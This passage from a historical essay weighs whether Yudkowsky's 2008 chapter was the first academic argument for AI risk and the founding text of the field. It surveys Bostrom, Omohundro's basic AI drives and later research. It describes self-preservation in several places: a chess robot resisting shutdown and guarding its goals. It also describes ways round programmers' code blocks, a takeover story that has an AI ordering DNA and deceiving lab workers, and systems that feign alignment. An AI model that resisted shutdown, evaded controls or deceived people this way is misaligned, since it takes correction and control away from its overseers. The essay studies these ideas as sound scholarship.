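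The better objection is that Bostrom's six-page paper covers everything very quickly. He says little about why competent programmers would get the goal wrong, or why they would not notice in time. Yudkowsky's story about the camouflaged tanks addresses both questions. Bostrom also cites work that Yudkowsky had put on the web, so some of the ideas Bostrom printed first were not his alone. This affects who deserves credit for the ideas, but claim B is about academic publication, and Bostrom published five years earlier.

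### Omohundro's chess robot

The last rival to Yudkowsky's chapter came out in the same year. In *The Basic AI Drives*, the American computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2007) set out to refute the idea that AI systems with harmless goals will be harmless. He posted the paper on his website on 30 November 2007. IOS Press published it in February 2008 in the proceedings of the First AGI (artificial general intelligence) Conference, which met in Memphis from 1 to 3 March. The volume containing Yudkowsky's chapter, edited by Bostrom and Cirkovic, has a publication date of 3 July 2008, so Omohundro was first in print by about five months.

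Omohundro used "drives" to mean tendencies, not feelings, that will be present in a sufficiently advanced system of any design unless someone explicitly counteracts them. In a ten-minute talk at the conference, later published as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), he explained them with the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess well.

Such a robot would have a reason to resist being switched off, because a robot that is off wins no games. Suppose that it expects to win 10,000 more games if it keeps running, and that some act of resistance would raise its chance of staying on by one percentage point. The expected gain is

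0.01 × 10,000 = 100 games,

so resistance is worthwhile whenever it costs fewer than 100 games. The calculation contains no fear of death and no hostility to whoever is reaching for the plug.

The other drives follow in much the same way. A better algorithm would win more games in every future year, so the robot has a reason to improve itself. It also has a reason to protect its goal, since a future version that preferred checkers would win fewer chess games. More computers, energy and matter would help with almost any goal, and the goal of winning at chess gives the robot no reason to care whom it hurts in getting them. Omohundro said the robot would behave like "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess".

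To describe what a self-improving system would become, he used expected utility theory from economics. A utility function gives each outcome a number, and a rational agent chooses the action with the highest average utility, weighted by probability. Agents that choose differently can lose resources for nothing. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will keep paying to travel in a circle. Competitors exploit the irrationalities they happen to find, but a machine that can inspect its own design could look for all of its irrationalities and remove them before they were exploited.

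Omohundro covered control just as thoroughly. He argued that if programmers block access to the machine's code, the machine will treat the block as another problem to solve. If they give it an aversion to changing its own code, it could build another agent to do the forbidden work, or add a new layer of software and change that instead. He also discussed exceptions. A robot whose goal is to increase the number in its win counter could simply change the number, so he advised stating goals in terms of events in the world. Carl Shulman, later a co-author of Yudkowsky's, suggested another exception, in which a machine in a conflict might deliberately add a desire for revenge to its goals and reveal it to its opponent as a deterrent.

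A weak point in the argument is its reliance on the long run. The utility theorem shows that an agent with consistent preferences acts as if it were maximising something, but not that this something includes thousands of future games. A program whose utility depended only on its next move would gain almost nothing by protecting itself. Omohundro's conclusions apply to machines that plan far ahead in the real world, as he assumed powerful systems would.

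Omohundro clearly meets the tests on subject and control. His mechanism is more rigorous than Yudkowsky's, but he did not take it as far. He described robots that steal resources and resist being turned off, and largely left readers to work out how this might lead to a global catastrophe. His brief advice in the talk was to design these systems very carefully and build human values into them. Yudkowsky's chapter also gives little detail on how to do this, so the difference is small. When Yudkowsky and colleagues restated the case for their institute in 2010, they cited Omohundro for the argument about resources.

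If dates of writing counted, Yudkowsky would come before Omohundro, since his draft was public 15 months before Omohundro's paper. But that would mean abandoning the rule about academic print, and Bostrom's 2003 paper would still be earlier.

### "Major" and "technical"

Omohundro's paper did not exist in January 2006, so it is irrelevant to Yudkowsky's sentence. The best defence of the sentence rests on the word "major", since the earlier academic works that come closest to a full argument are short. De Garis's article in the *Revue* is about nine pages long, Vinge's paper is twelve and Bostrom's is six, while Yudkowsky's printed chapter is 38.

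Later scholars have described the early literature in similar terms. In a history of AI safety research, Burden and colleagues (2023) called most thought on the subject before 2000 "extremely speculative". In a review of Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Brundage wrote that earlier work on long-term AI risks had mostly appeared in conference papers, wide-ranging edited volumes and journalistic books. The 2004 and 2005 entries in the *AI risk bibliography (draft)*, posted on LessWrong, include two essays in an online journal, a paper self-published by Yudkowsky's institute, an unpublished manuscript by Hibbard and a book by de Garis from a small press. Posner's opening chapter, published by Oxford University Press, is a rare exception.

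The word "technical" also supports the defence. Philosophers and computer scientists had been writing about making machines behave ethically since at least 1992. But according to the *FAI FAQ draft*, a short history of Friendly AI on LessWrong, this work concerned less powerful machines, and Friendly AI researchers did not regularly cite it. A commenter on the draft suggested that this was because machine ethicists mostly wanted to attach a separate ethics module to a working system, whereas Friendly AI researchers thought ethics had to be part of the whole design.

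So Yudkowsky's sentence described the size of the literature fairly but was too dismissive of its content. Bostrom's 2003 paper contained most of the main steps of Yudkowsky's argument, and was more than a passing remark or a prediction. A reader of the 2006 draft who relied on the sentence would not have known that Bostrom, who edited the book, had already published those steps.

The defence also creates a problem for claim B, because the standards it uses to exclude Bostrom and Omohundro count against Yudkowsky's chapter too. If a work must be technical to count, the chapter hardly qualifies, since it is an essay for non-specialists with almost no mathematics beyond the comparison with Fermi's reactor. If conference papers and chapters in wide-ranging volumes are too slight to be major works, then so is his chapter.

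Claim B is therefore false as stated. Yudkowsky's chapter comes first only if shorter works are excluded, so it was probably the first extended argument for AI risk in an academic venue. An earlier one may have gone unnoticed in another conference volume. Yudkowsky used the extra length to address questions that Bostrom had left open in 2003, such as why people misjudge unfamiliar minds.

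## Whether it founded the field

Claim C, that later researchers built their field on the chapter, is hard to establish. Yudkowsky had already posted many of the chapter's ideas online, so people who used them may not have got them from the Oxford book.

### What Yudkowsky had already written

Yudkowsky's institute issued *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a work of close to 280 pages, on 15 June 2001. It appeared on the institute's own website, which is not an academic venue. Yudkowsky wrote that AIs able to make plans in the real world might quickly improve far beyond the human level. He concluded that designers could not rely on such an AI having limited intelligence or false beliefs, and should cautiously assume that nobody could restrain it by force. About 30 pages deal with anthropomorphism, the first error he discusses in the 2008 chapter.

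One example from 2001 anticipates the chapter's passage on communism. Yudkowsky imagines a world where two political factions fight over which side of the road to drive on. Both want fewer accidents and disagree only about which side is safer. A Friendly AI in charge of traffic should send cars to whichever side actually causes fewer accidents, rather than adopt either faction's policy. In both texts, the mistake is to build in a means instead of the end people care about.

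In another example, someone asks an AI to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, and it turns the solar system into computing material, killing everyone. Yudkowsky may not have invented this story, since Russell and Norvig's textbook credits a similar one to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. Yudkowsky's response in 2001 was hopeful. He pointed out that the story frightens listeners only because they can tell that the AI has behaved badly. If programmers could give an AI the same understanding, he suggested, they might not have to compromise on its design.

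By 2008 Yudkowsky was more cautious about this. In his chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic, he says that making a machine do what its programmers mean is a major technical challenge in its own right. If they defined success as their own satisfaction with the code, a superintelligent machine might rewrite their brains to make them as satisfied as possible.

Yudkowsky had already discussed what an AI should aim for in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), another paper from his institute. He gives the example of a person who must choose between two boxes and guesses that a diamond is in box A, when it is in box B. The person decides to take A but in a sense wants B, and Yudkowsky calls this their volition. He proposed that a powerful AI should act on humanity's volition, meaning what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be, wherever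 those wishes agreed. The 2008 chapter does not develop this proposal.

Most of the chapter's main ideas therefore have an earlier source:

| Idea in the 2008 chapter | Earlier versions |
|---|---|
| Machines that design better machines could leave people far behind | Good (1959, 1965) |
| A capable machine may pursue a badly chosen goal with disastrous results | Wiener (1960), Yudkowsky (2001), Bostrom (2002, 2003) |
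| People wrongly expect machines to have humanlike motives | Yudkowsky (2001), Bostrom (2003) |
| A machine with good goals would have reason to keep them | Bostrom (2003) |
| Friendly superintelligence could help with other dangers | Bostrom (2003) |
| "Friendly AI" as the name of a research problem | Yudkowsky (2001) |

The comparison with Fermi's reactor, the Fallacy of the Giant Cheesecake and the division between philosophical and technical failure seem to be new in the chapter. They explain and organise the problem well, which matters for claim C because people often learn a subject from whoever explains it best. The chapter was also much easier to read than the 2001 work and about a seventh as long.

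### Who used the chapter

Yudkowsky meant the chapter to replace his earlier work. In a June 2006 message to the mailing lists, he called the draft "the new standard introductory material on Friendly AI" and asked people to redirect links from *Creating Friendly AI* to it. *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life* (Beard and Torres, 2024) notes that he later disowned everything he had written in 2002 or earlier. The institute's website offers the August 2006 draft in Chinese and Korean. This shows how hard the institute promoted the text, but it is weak evidence of how many people the text persuaded.

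Authors outside the institute provide better evidence. In the 2009 edition of their textbook, Russell and Norvig cite the chapter for the view that designers should build friendliness in from the start, while recognising that their designs may be flawed and that the machine will change as it learns. This early endorsement was important because the book was the standard introduction to AI for university students, though it takes up only a few sentences of a very long textbook.

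Bostrom made more use of the chapter in *Superintelligence* (2014). He quotes Yudkowsky on how people exaggerate the distance between a village idiot and Einstein, which could make a machine's steady progress look like a sudden jump. He also retells the chapter's most detailed takeover story, in which an AI works out how proteins fold, emails DNA sequences to laboratories that make molecules to order, and uses payment or deception to get someone to mix the results. The mixture forms a crude molecular machine, which the AI uses to build better ones. Bostrom also discusses coherent extrapolated volition at length, but his source for it is the 2004 paper.

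The chapter's line about people being made of atoms reached a wider public when the British science journalist Tom Chivers took the title of his 2019 book, *The AI Does Not Hate You*, from it. Yudkowsky was still using the argument in 2016, when he challenged the economist Bryan Caplan to say which step in the case for AI risk he rejected. Yudkowsky's list, which Caplan (2016) reproduces, includes the point about atoms under the heading "instrumental convergence". Another heading is the "orthogonality thesis", the claim that a machine of any intelligence could have almost any goal. Caplan agreed with Yudkowsky that AIs are not automatically nice but found the rest of what he wrote under that heading too "jargony" to judge.

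Both headings are Bostrom's terms, from a 2012 paper. The point about atoms was in the chapter, but by 2016 even Yudkowsky was presenting it in Bostrom's vocabulary. "Alignment" has also largely replaced "Friendly AI". In the Oxford volume's introduction, Bostrom and Cirkovic describe a Friendly goal system as one that "aligns the system's goals with genuine human values", but they use "aligns" as an ordinary verb, so this is weak evidence that the later term came from the book.

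### Where historians place the beginning

*From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden and colleagues, 2023) is the fullest history of the field that bears on claim C. It divides the field's past into three eras. In the twentieth century, writers such as Good and Vinge speculated about machines more intelligent than people. In the 2000s, Yudkowsky and Bostrom began using decision theory to reason about AI, treating it as a rational agent that tries to get as much as possible of whatever it values. The third era began soon after *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, when research and funding grew quickly.

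Burden and colleagues give Yudkowsky a large part in the second era, but the works of his that they discuss are from 2001 and 2004. They credit Omohundro and Bostrom with the argument that machines with very different goals would seek many of the same means. They attribute much of the later growth to *Superintelligence* and to deep learning, the method of training large neural networks that took off in 2012. This does not show that the 2008 chapter had no influence, since a history can leave out a widely read text. But claim C is harder to defend when historians who treat Yudkowsky as a central figure can explain his contribution without the chapter.

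The research itself points the same way. Burden and colleagues describe four prominent lines of work:

- Iterated amplification breaks a task that people cannot check into smaller tasks that they can.
- Debate has two AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge.
- Interpretability tries to find out what is happening inside neural networks.
- Embedded agency looks for a mathematical account of how an AI relates to the world it is part of.

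Only embedded agency comes from Yudkowsky's institute. The other three are mostly attempts to supervise or understand large neural networks. In the chapter, Yudkowsky compared early hopes for neural networks to alchemy, and he wanted researchers to understand a design before they built it. Most later researchers have instead worked on the safety of systems they do not fully understand.

The chapter did anticipate one of these researchers' main worries. In Yudkowsky's story about the tanks, a network passes its tests after learning the wrong thing. Burden and colleagues describe a more alarming version, in which training produces a system that only pretends to share its makers' aim and pursues a different one after release. This resemblance does not show that later researchers got the idea from the chapter.

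The institute continued some of the chapter's work in a more technical form. In a 2015 paper, Nate Soares and colleagues, including Yudkowsky, asked how much value a machine should place on being shut down. As Burden and colleagues explain, if the value is too low, the machine will resist shutdown. If it is too high, the machine will try to make people press the shutdown button. If the programmers balance these two incentives exactly, the machine has a reason to take large risks and force a shutdown whenever things go less than very well. The paper gave readers a precise version of a problem that the chapter had only given them a reason to care about.

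Beard and Torres tell the history of a wider field, the study of all existential risks. They say it became a unified field with Bostrom's 2002 paper, and describe three overlapping waves of work. Researchers in the first wave hoped that technology would let humanity become something greater, and feared losing that future. The second wave grew out of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources, and brought in much more money and many more people. Work in the third wave focuses less on single causes of disaster and more on the weaknesses of whole societies.

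On this account, Yudkowsky's influence also came early. Beard and Torres say that Bostrom's 2002 example of a machine that turns the solar system into a calculator echoed him, and they trace the idea to a type of failure that Yudkowsky had named "subgoal stomp" in 2001. They mention the Oxford volume mainly for sorting disasters by cause. That sorting gave researchers a clear plan to trace each route to catastrophe and find a way to block it. This is a reason to credit the editors with helping to shape the field, but it applies as much to the chapters on volcanoes and pandemics as to Yudkowsky's.

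People deciding what to fund also turned to Bostrom. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* recommended *Superintelligence* as "the most detailed argument" for one potential risk from AI, though it did not endorse everything in the book. In 2008, Yudkowsky's chapter might reasonably have been described the same way.

Other accounts trace the field's origins to work before Yudkowsky's. The International AI Safety Report, a review backed by many governments, cites Wiener and Good as early voices. In *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh argue that AI safety grew out of older work on making technology safe, and that much of it does not concern human extinction. Their argument is persuasive for AI safety as a whole, but claim C is about the narrower field of AI risk, in which Yudkowsky played a much larger part.

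Claim C is therefore too strong. The chapter was an influential introduction to the field, and Bostrom brought some of its arguments to a much larger audience by using it in *Superintelligence*. But the problem, most of the vocabulary and most of the later research came from other sources. It is much easier to defend calling Yudkowsky one of the field's founders than calling the chapter its founding text.

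### The first organised group

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares make a different claim, that their institute was the first organised group to raise the issue. How early it could have done so depends on when it began. Burden and colleagues say Yudkowsky founded it in 2000. Beard and Torres give 2005, which cannot be right because the institute published *Creating Friendly AI* in 2001.

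The claim is plausible if "organised group" means a lasting organisation. The men who met at Lake Como in 1972 discussed many of the same dangers but left no organisation behind. The institute, however, began with the aim of building advanced AI safely, and only later stopped trying to speed up its arrival. Burden and colleagues could not establish exactly when this happened. But the 2001 work is full of warnings, so the institute was raising the issue even while it hoped to build advanced AI. None of this supports the idea that the chapter founded the field, because it came out eight years after the institute's founding.

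### Why people might remember it as the first

No source explains how the chapter came to be described as the first academic statement of AI risk, but citation habits probably contributed. Academics usually prefer to cite a university press book over a long document on an institute's website. If they cite Yudkowsky's ideas through the 2008 chapter, those ideas appear to date from 2008.

Reference lists can strengthen this impression. In a typical example, *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* cites six works to show that there have been many publications on AI safety "in recent years". The works are listed by date, starting with "Yudkowsky 2008". This is an accurate list of recent work, but a reader in a hurry could take its first entry for the start of the subject.

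The free draft, in which Yudkowsky reported finding no major works to cite, probably made it easier to mistake the chapter for the first academic statement of AI risk. Readers who first learned about the intelligence explosion, misplaced goals and the failure of simple controls from that draft had little reason to look for Wiener's article or Bostrom's 2003 paper.
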